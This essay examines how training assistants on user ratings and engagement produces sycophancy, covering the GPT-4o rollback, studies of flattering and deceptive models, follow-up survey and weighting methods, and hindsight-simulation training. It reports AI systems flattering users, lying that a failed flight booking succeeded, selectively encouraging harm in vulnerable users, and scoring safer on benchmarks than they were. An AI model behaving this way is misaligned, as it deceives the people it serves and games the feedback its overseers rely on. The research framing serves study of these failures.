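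OpenAI's standard tests had looked good. People in the A/B test liked the new version, judging by their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these people were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and followed the A/B test results.

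Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, from late March. The return took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March one. The company kept the March version because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions.

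OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over a model's behavior even if the A/B test looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' judgments and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, it had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. The fuller account doesn't explain how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

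### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI was more certain about what it had done than about why the model changed.

| Claim | How OpenAI presented it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward from thumbs ratings | As fact |
| People in the A/B test seemed to like the update | As fact |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | As fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
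| User feedback amplified the shift | As likely |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | As something seen in some cases, without evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could measure how much the thumbs reward contributed by training the same model without it and comparing the two. Neither account reports such a comparison.

The suspected mechanism is plausible, though. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 30% it still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69, but at 40% it scores lower, 0.68 to 0.72. Starting from 20%, two changes that each add ten percentage points could look harmless in separate tests but produce a flattering model when combined. OpenAI said that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

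### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Even a slight user preference for flattery can lead training to produce a lot of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, training makes a model agree with users more often if its agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers.

Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the usual formula for reward models, its reward is then about 0.2 points higher. If nothing else affects the reward, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

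e^(0.2β),

where β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. A model that agreed 30% of the time at first would agree 34% of the time with β at 1, and 76% of the time with β at 10. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting the smallest penalty for agreement that prevents the increase. In this example the penalty is 0.2, and the model would still agree 30% of the time.

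But users are often right, and a penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from telling them so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2026) therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three public datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgments in five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

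The exceptions matter for a company that trains on its own users' ratings. When people made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

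Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found better evidence about memory than OpenAI had in 2025. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The users were synthetic, but real assistants with memory also receive notes about the person they are answering.

### Simulated users and real ratings

Researchers had warned about training on user ratings before OpenAI's update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They collected conversations, trained the model toward those with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, and repeated the process with the newly trained model.

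In one setting, the user asks for a flight and the booking software fails. The user can't see the failure and gives a bad rating if the assistant admits it. After training, the assistant claimed that it had made the booking. A real traveler would give a thumbs-up that evening and find out at the airport that there was no booking.

Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of traveling, for example by bringing up the weather. In another setting, where the assistant acted as a therapist, adding standard safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. But the examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

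In the therapy setting, the model also learned to encourage harmful behavior only in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were just 2% of the simulated users, and to give the rest appropriate advice. This would probably look like a small improvement in an A/B test. If the 2% raised their approval from 50% to 90% and nobody else changed their ratings, average approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points.

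The researchers used only simulated users and chose how those users would respond. The GPT-4o update later showed that a model can become sycophantic in a real product after its developer adds user ratings to the reward. It didn't show that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people.

There is now evidence from real ratings too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's assistant, classify more than 500,000 of its conversations that users had rated. They found that conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, or to let the model make moral judgments or personal decisions for them, got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

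Conversations with signs that people had acted on false beliefs still had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, and most of these people seemed to go on believing. But the share was well below average when people had sent a message Claude wrote for them and came back to say they regretted it. The low ratings therefore come from people who discovered the problem and returned to the same conversation. Someone who sends the message, regrets it and never comes back leaves at most the original thumbs-up.

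These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation, so the comparison can't show that the risky parts led to the thumbs-up. Training on broader human preferences may also do less harm than training on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When Sharma, McCain and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the share of risky answers hardly changed, and it didn't fall even though Anthropic had trained the model to favor honest and harmless answers.

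### What a return visit means

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback since the update and was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term". It didn't describe the new measure, only return visits, which it takes as evidence that people find ChatGPT useful. This can be consistent with the company's other claim, that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". Someone who gets a quick answer to a different question every morning spends little time and returns often.

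Whether returns measure success depends on who comes back. Let s be the share of people whose problem the assistant solves, a the share of those people who return the next week, and b the share of everyone else who returns. The overall return rate is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b = b + s × (a − b).

The return rate rises with the success rate only if people whose problem was solved are more likely to return than people whose problem wasn't. In the earlier example, version A of an assistant solves 80% of problems and version B solves 50%. Suppose 24% of people with a solved problem return because they have a new one. If people who were let down mostly switch to a competitor and only 10% return, the return rate is 21% for A and 17% for B, which correctly ranks A higher. If 60% of the people who were let down come back to try again, the return rate is 31% for A and 42% for B, which ranks the worse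 version higher.

A company could correct for some of this by checking whether people return with a new problem or the old one. Dependence is harder to detect, because a person who relies on an assistant too much may bring it a new question every day and like every answer.

| A month of using an assistant | Days used | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets help with a different task every workday | 20 | Yes |
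| Asks one question about a lease and gets the right answer | 1 | Yes |
| Tries a new fix for the same crash every workday | 20 | No |
| Asks for reassurance every workday and stops calling friends | 20 | Probably not |

OpenAI had evidence of the last problem before it wrote the statement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe its research with MIT, which included a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI therefore can't assume that ChatGPT helps its most frequent users the most, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused the outcomes, since people who are already lonely may turn to a chatbot more. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some of its heaviest users came back daily for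 hours at a time.

The company has nevertheless kept daily use as a goal. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Some people had become very attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Many protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Their loyalty could mean that the model was good for them or that they had come to depend on it, and the count of daily users would be the same either way.

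OpenAI's August statement also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. To learn whether the reminders leave people better off, which return visits don't measure, the company could show them to a random half of heavy users and ask both groups about their lives a few months later.

### Reactions inside the conversation

People also give feedback in words, such as by writing "that's wrong" or asking the same question again. Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the messages in the later parts of long conversations contained feedback. Most of it was negative. Praise was rare, and it was sometimes misleading because some users praised a model for answering harmful requests it should have refused.

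To test whether complaints could improve a model, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about. In one version it was given the complaint, and in the other it started again from the original question. They then trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. One of these, Vicuna-7B, scored as follows on MT-Bench, a test of short questions, and WildBench, a test of longer, more complex ones.

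| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Answers rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

One possible reason for the drop on WildBench is that its questions already contain detailed instructions. A model that has learned to guess what people left unsaid may follow such instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the AI judges researchers use to compare answers are at fault. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert errors, such as changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. The same model wrote a complaint explaining how to fix each error. They asked a large and a small model to improve the answers, with and without the complaint.

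| | Problems fixed without the complaint | Problems fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the cases where only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem. With the large model's answers, an AI judge preferred the corrected one in only 54.6% of cases with inserted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. Improvements in style seemed to affect its choices. This may explain why earlier studies, which also relied on automated judges, found so little value in complaints.

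The results for real conversations are less certain. An AI also judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed closely with a human on the inserted errors but only weakly on the real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the feedback, so they haven't shown that such a model would have done better than Liu and colleagues' models. But the results show that users can supply information a model would otherwise miss.

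Users can complain about an error only if they have noticed it. In the experiment, the simulated complaint came from the model that had inserted the error, so it was always right. A real person might read the command that deletes every account, write "thanks" and run it the following week. Their last message would count as positive feedback, and their complaint would go to a colleague or into a new conversation. A better method for reading complaints can't help when the person leaves before noticing the error. Finding such errors requires asking the person later, as researchers have done in a trial of AI advice, or simulating what would happen next.

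Many people who do notice a problem don't mention it either. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained feedback. The higher figure from Liu and colleagues covers messages late in long conversations, so the two may be compatible. From interviews with 16 regular users of AI assistants, the paper also identifies four barriers to good feedback, one of which is that people have trouble verifying the answers.

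### What advertisers pay for

ChatGPT now carries ads, which changes what OpenAI earns from a conversation. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*, The Next Web reports that a sales document from March 2026 offered ads for as little as $15 per thousand views. In the example with a thousand people who each had one problem, version A solved more problems than version B but wrote 1,800 answers to B's 3,000. At that price, with one ad beside every answer, OpenAI would earn $27 from A and $45 from B.

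Anthropic made a similar argument against advertisements in Claude in *Claude is a space to think* in February 2026. It said ads would create an incentive to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong use, since a subscriber pays the same for one message as for a hundred. But a company still has an incentive to keep people returning, because subscribers who no longer need an assistant may cancel, as they do on a dating site.

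OpenAI also lets advertisers pay per click, which removes the direct reward for showing more advertisements. But people may click on more advertisements when an answer is bad, as Bing's users did when a bug worsened its results. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the system chooses advertisements by their expected relevance and outcomes, and advertisers can also aim for conversions, such as purchases.

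None of this shows that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. A conversion does at least happen after the user leaves, but it is the advertiser's goal and may not be the user's. If ChatGPT explains how to repair a washing machine, no advertiser pays for a successful repair, but a purchase counts as a conversion if the repair fails and the user buys a new machine through an advertisement.

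## What people report weeks after taking an AI's advice

When someone gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up, they usually haven't acted on the answer yet. A company could wait a few weeks and ask how things turned out. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial that did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

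### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The trial's 2,302 participants were broadly representative of UK adults. They filled in questionnaires on their mood, health, sleep and social life, and chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

In eight versions, the model discussed a problem in the area the person had chosen. These versions varied in whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and whether it could see the person's questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, people talked to it about a hobby or interest. Participants repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation. About 95% also completed a follow-up two to three weeks later, when they answered the questionnaires again and said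 whether they had followed the advice. There was no sign that dropout differed between the versions.

Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who talked about hobbies. Right after the conversation, the people who discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with an uncertainty range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so any lasting benefit is probably very small.

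Talking to a friendly chatbot for 20 minutes may cheer people up whatever the subject. Both groups did this, so comparing them isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem and getting advice on it. The comparison can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone talked to the model.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 US students a well-being app with an AI coach for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. The students with the app reported somewhat more positive feelings and less loneliness, but no significant change in depression or anxiety. This comparison shows how students did with the app versus without it, but some of the gain may have come from getting attention or expecting to improve. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

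### What "I followed the advice" can show

Nobody checked whether Luettgau's participants had done what they reported. Some may have misremembered, or said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. The two groups also received different advice, and trying a new board game is easier than apologizing to a sister.

Even when people accurately report that they followed an AI's advice, this doesn't show that the advice changed what they did, because some people who go to bed earlier after GPT-4o suggests it would have done so anyway. Researchers could measure the advice's effect by giving one specific suggestion to a random half of the participants and asking everyone whether they took the suggested action.

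People who followed the advice also improved more in well-being than people who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, where the difference was if anything larger. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, followers in both groups answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than non-followers. A company that surveyed only people who had asked for advice would probably conclude from these answers that its advice worked.

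Between 6% and 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, or moved into the range that suggests a disorder. The advice probably wasn't the cause, because the rates were about the same in the control group, who had talked about hobbies. The trial doesn't show that such advice is always safe, because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. This limit matters because more than 60% of people followed even the highest-stakes advice.

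### When the early verdict and the later one differ

Four longer experiments also let us compare what people think of an AI while they use it with what happens over days or weeks.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. Another 1,506 people talked to the model only once and answered questions a month later.

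In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants who were given an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times in three weeks.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third had no information about them.

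In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the assistants' websites in the participants' browsers.

| Experiment | Early verdict | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | People felt slightly worse after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby | No difference after two to three weeks |
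| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than cold ones | 4 points more engaging by the 20th session, and no benefit to psychological or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | People rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one | Satisfaction with real-world social life was lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 |
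| Akbulut and colleagues | People were less willing to take advice from the personalized versions | The gap was much smaller by the fifth day |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not measured | Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more with two weeks off AI than with one day, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks later |

The two verdicts conflicted only in the sycophancy experiment. In a separate test, 500 people chose which of three versions they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A company that relied on users' choices or session ratings would therefore release the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives. The harm was small, though, and people didn't spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues also picked topics where the user was considering something unwise, so agreement was more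 likely to do damage than in ordinary use.

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people's early judgments correctly identified which versions they found more engaging but exaggerated the difference. They conclude that the short-term preferences companies train on overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behavior in the long run. Return visits might not correct this error, because people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they found the model less engaging.

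Asking about helpfulness instead of enjoyment would have avoided the problem in that experiment, because people found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout. But it would have failed in the sycophancy experiment, where people thought the flattering version was more helpful.

An early test would have underestimated personalization. The version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on the first day, so people's initial reluctance to take its advice may have come from its instructions. Akbulut and colleagues also found that people in two of the three groups ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Every group used AI, so we can't tell whether the conversations caused this. The study ended with the last conversation, so nobody found out how the advice worked out.

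No rating of an answer would reveal an effect on loneliness. Most of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some of those who took a break from it said they had asked friends, family or colleagues instead. The group that took a break met more people in person than the other group but didn't work significantly less. They also felt more competent and in control of their lives, but this difference appeared only in the survey two weeks after the break ended.

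These results are less secure than those of the advice trial. Everyone knew how long they had to give up AI, and their general mood and well-being didn't change significantly. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group only $5.71, which may be why 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74.3% of the one-day group did. If the people who dropped out of one group were lonelier than those who dropped out of the other, dropout could account for part of the effect. But Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for it.

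### Calling patients after an AI-assisted visit

Clinicians have long checked on patients after they leave. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Its AI Consult tool uses an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians in early 2025. Doctors reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

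Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they felt better and whether they had gone to another clinic or pharmacy. They got answers for 38.5% of visits with the tool and 38.6% without it. The similar response rates are reassuring, but different kinds of patients could still have answered in each group. The researchers treated the patients' reports as exploratory because about 60% of the outcomes were missing.

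A later trial at Penda had much more complete follow-up. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and lost contact with only about 1% of them. Each patient had agreed to take part in the trial, whereas the earlier study relied on the clinics' routine calls.

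Independent experts again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher for these clinicians, and the odds for a treatment plan were 71% higher. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 patients whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

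After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the raw result because patients were split unevenly between the two groups at some clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. If patients at such a clinic were sicker than elsewhere, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

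The tool may have prevented some failures, but the trial couldn't show that it did. Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so even with more than 9,000 people, the margin of error on the raw difference is about 0.6 percentage points. Clinicians also often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. In 1,000 cases with a red alert, experts judged 92% of the advice fully or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

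When failures are this rare, missing outcomes for even 1% of patients matter. The trial lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. In the very unlikely case that treatment failed for all 61 and none of the 29, the failure rates would be 3.4% and 2.0%.

### When helped users are more likely to reply

A company that emails its users will probably hear from a smaller share of them than either Penda study did. Suppose its assistant helps 500 of 1,000 users, and 60% of those users reply to the survey, compared with 30% of the others.

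| | Helped | Not helped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 300 | 150 | 450 |

Among the replies, 300 of 450, or 67%, come from people the assistant helped.

A higher reply rate doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate. If reminders raised the reply rates to 90% among people who were helped and 45% among those who weren't, the result would still be 67%, because people who were helped would still be twice as likely to reply. If reminders raised the rates to 80% and 70%, the result would be 53%. From the original replies alone, without knowing anything about the people who didn't reply, the company can say only that the assistant helped between 30% and 85% of its users.

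### Weighting the replies

Weighting gives more influence to replies from groups that rarely reply. Suppose the company finds that the 1,000 users above fall into two equal groups.

| | Regular users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 |
| Actually helped | 400 | 100 |
| Reply rate | 70% | 20% |
| Replies | 350 | 100 |
| Replies from people who were helped | 280 | 20 |
| Weight of each reply | 1.43 | 5 |

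Each weight is 1 divided by the reply rate, so a reply from an occasional user counts as five. The 280 positive replies from regular users count as 400 and the 20 from occasional users as 100, which gives the correct total of 500 out of 1,000.

The weighting works because, within each group, people are equally likely to reply whether or not the assistant helped them. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", meaning that what the company knows about people fully accounts for any link between replying and the outcome. The result could be wrong if people the assistant helped were more likely to reply. If it had helped half of each group, and in both groups 60% of the people it helped had replied but only 30% of the others, the weighted result would still be 67% instead of the correct 50%. The company can't tell from the replies alone which situation it is in.

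Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few people's replies count much more than the others. The 450 weighted replies are about as informative as 311 unweighted ones.

Ibrahim et al. and Zhao et al. used a related method called full-information maximum likelihood, which also uses the answers people gave before they dropped out. It assumes that people who dropped out would have later answered like those who had given similar answers and stayed. That assumption fails if someone is satisfied for the first two weeks, takes bad advice in the third and quits because of it.

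### The Heckman correction

Sometimes people reply for reasons that are related to the outcome but that the company can't observe. The economist James Heckman's correction tries to account for this by modeling the reply and the outcome together.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) returned. Most of the others had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, so no reminder could have reached them. People who had used the chatbots intensively were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being.

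The correction starts with an equation that predicts each person's chance of replying from what the researchers know about them. The equation gives the person a score z, and their chance of replying is Φ(z), the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. A second equation predicts the outcome. Among people who reply, the average outcome is

(what the second equation predicts) + ρ × σ × λ, where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z).

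Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, σ is the spread in outcomes that the second equation doesn't explain, and ρ is the correlation between unobserved reasons for replying and unobserved influences on the outcome. λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is large for people who were unlikely to reply.

Someone with a 20% chance of replying who does reply probably had an unusual reason, such as being delighted with how things turned out. For that person λ is 1.40, and for someone with a 70% chance it is 0.50. If ρ × σ is 0.3, replies will be 0.42 points too high on average from people with a 20% chance of replying and 0.15 points too high from people with a 70% chance. The researchers include λ in the second equation to estimate this effect and remove it.

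The method assumes that the unobserved influences follow a joint normal distribution. To be reliable, it also needs a variable that affects whether people reply but has no separate effect on the outcome. Without one, the effect of λ is hard to distinguish from those of age, past use and the other variables that appear in both equations. Zhang and colleagues included the number of tasks each person had previously completed successfully on Prolific. People who had completed more tasks were much more likely to return, but someone who does a lot of paid surveys may also spend more time alone, which could affect their well-being directly.

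With the correction, Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept using the chatbots intensively had slightly lower well-being a year later and spent less time with other people in person. They acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate all the bias from people who didn't return. As with OpenAI's research on heavy ChatGPT users, loneliness may have led to the chatbot use instead of the other way around.

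### What a company could copy

A company should choose users at random, then choose one conversation from each, and contact them outside the product. If it chose among conversations instead, someone who had a hundred in a month would be a hundred times as likely to get the survey as someone who had one. A question inside the app reaches only people who come back. Hinge's survey about dates has the same problem.

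How long to wait before asking people whether advice helped depends on the advice. Someone can say the next day whether a recipe worked, but may need months to know whether changing jobs was a good idea. A company could randomly assign people to be asked after three days, three weeks or three months and compare their answers. "I haven't tried it yet" needs to be a separate answer, or advice that works later will be counted as a failure. For some advice, such as help with finding a job, official records could replace the question.

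Paying people helps get them to reply to a follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 an hour for the follow-up. Zhang and colleagues also raised their payment, from $4 to $10, but still lost most of their participants over a year. All these people had signed up to do research for money, so ordinary users would probably reply less often.

Varying the payment at random would be even more useful. Suppose a small payment gets the 450 replies in the earlier example, and a larger one, offered to another 1,000 users, gets replies from 85% of the people who were helped and 65% of the others. The company then gets 750 replies, 57% of them from people who were helped. Only 125 of the 300 additional replies, or 42%, are positive, so the company learns that reluctant people were helped less often. Random payments also meet the Heckman correction's requirement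 for a variable that affects who replies but not whether last month's advice worked.

Protecting privacy is harder for a company than for researchers whose participants have agreed to a follow-up. An email that asks "Did you leave your husband?" could do serious harm if the wrong person reads it. The company should ask for permission first, leave the subject out of the email, and show the question only after the user logs in. It has to keep a link between the person and the conversation until the answer arrives, so it should let people opt out, and it should delete the link afterward.

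Survey replies are fairly cheap. At £18 an hour, a three-minute survey costs 90p, so 100,000 labeled conversations would cost £90,000. But if 20% of people reply, the company has to send 500,000 invitations. It could then train a model to predict the answers for all other conversations, as YouTube and Meta do with their surveys about videos. That model would learn any bias in who replies and, like Zendesk's AI check, couldn't detect from a conversation whether the advice had worked.

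Using the predictions as a reward is riskier than using them to monitor quality. A label that arrives three weeks later doesn't show which of 30 answers helped, or whether the person would have solved the problem anyway. A model trained to raise the predicted score could also learn to imitate the tone of conversations people remember fondly. If a company trains on the predictions, it should keep collecting new replies that it never uses for training, to check whether a higher score still means more people were helped.

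Comparing two versions of an assistant takes far fewer replies, and assigning users at random lets the company attribute a difference in outcomes to the version. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 52% of users helped, a company needs about 9,800 replies for each version. At a 20% response rate, it would send about 98,000 invitations in total and pay less than £18,000 for replies. It would still have to check that the new version hasn't changed who replies. If a friendlier tone raised the reply rate from 20% to 22% among helped users only, the results could show a similar improvement even if the new version helped no more people.

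## Training a model on simulated consequences

A company that asks people weeks later whether its advice worked gets answers late and for only some conversations. A simulator can produce a simulated outcome for every conversation within seconds. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues use a simulator to collect hindsight feedback, a judgment given after learning how an interaction turned out, and call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

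### Why an immediate rating is a forecast

If people rate advice before acting on it, the advice can inflate its own rating. Suppose a shop has one television left. Its listing doesn't give the resolution, and 40% of such televisions have the 8K screen the customer needs. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no television 0, so buying it is worth 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, on average. If the shop's assistant claims that the screen is 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, the customer expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing and expects 0, so the unfounded claim gets the better rating.

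Liang and colleagues call what the person expects the foresight value. Let s be the facts that decide the outcome, such as the television's resolution, and z the person's state of mind after the conversation. In slightly simplified notation, the foresight value is

E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z),

where U is how well things turn out for the person and b is what they believe about the facts. The hindsight value is

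E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from W(s),

where W is a simulator's model of the world. U depends on z in both cases, because the conversation affects what the person goes on to do. In the foresight value, the conversation also affects what they believe about the television. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value by making a bad purchase sound good, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the person to a better purchase.

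This works only if the assistant's claims don't affect the simulator, which engineers can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. In the example, the simulator then samples an 8K screen 40% of the time, whatever the assistant claimed. The false claim gets −0.2 and the honest answer gets 0.

### From a conversation to a training example

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. For each conversation, the assistant gets a table with the features of three products. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays a customer who has one firm requirement and can see at most the prices. The customer asks questions, reasons about the answers, and chooses one product or none. The simulator then reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement. After dealing with two shops, the customer decides which one gave the better service. For immediate feedback,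 the customer makes the same comparison without seeing the outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training on each task.

They measured success separately, with a utility score that was not used in training. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one of their examples, the customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. The listing for television B doesn't give its resolution. Suppose it turns out to be 4K.

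| Purchase | Price | Resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | 4K | −1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

An assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that television B was 8K, and the customer chose it. At that point, the customer seemed to have found the right television for $428 less than television C, which an assistant trained with hindsight recommended. A customer who compares the two assistants after learning B's resolution will prefer the one trained with hindsight.

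Liang and colleagues trained on these comparisons in two ways. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for the last step of RLHF, in which a reward model scores the assistant's new answers. It maximizes the average of

r − β × log(π/π₀),

where r is the score, π is the probability that the assistant now gives this answer, and π₀ is the probability that it would have given it before training. A larger β means a larger penalty for drifting away from the original model.

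The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs neither a reward model nor new answers. For each recorded comparison, it calculates

m = β × [log(π/π₀) for the preferred answer − log(π/π₀) for the other answer]

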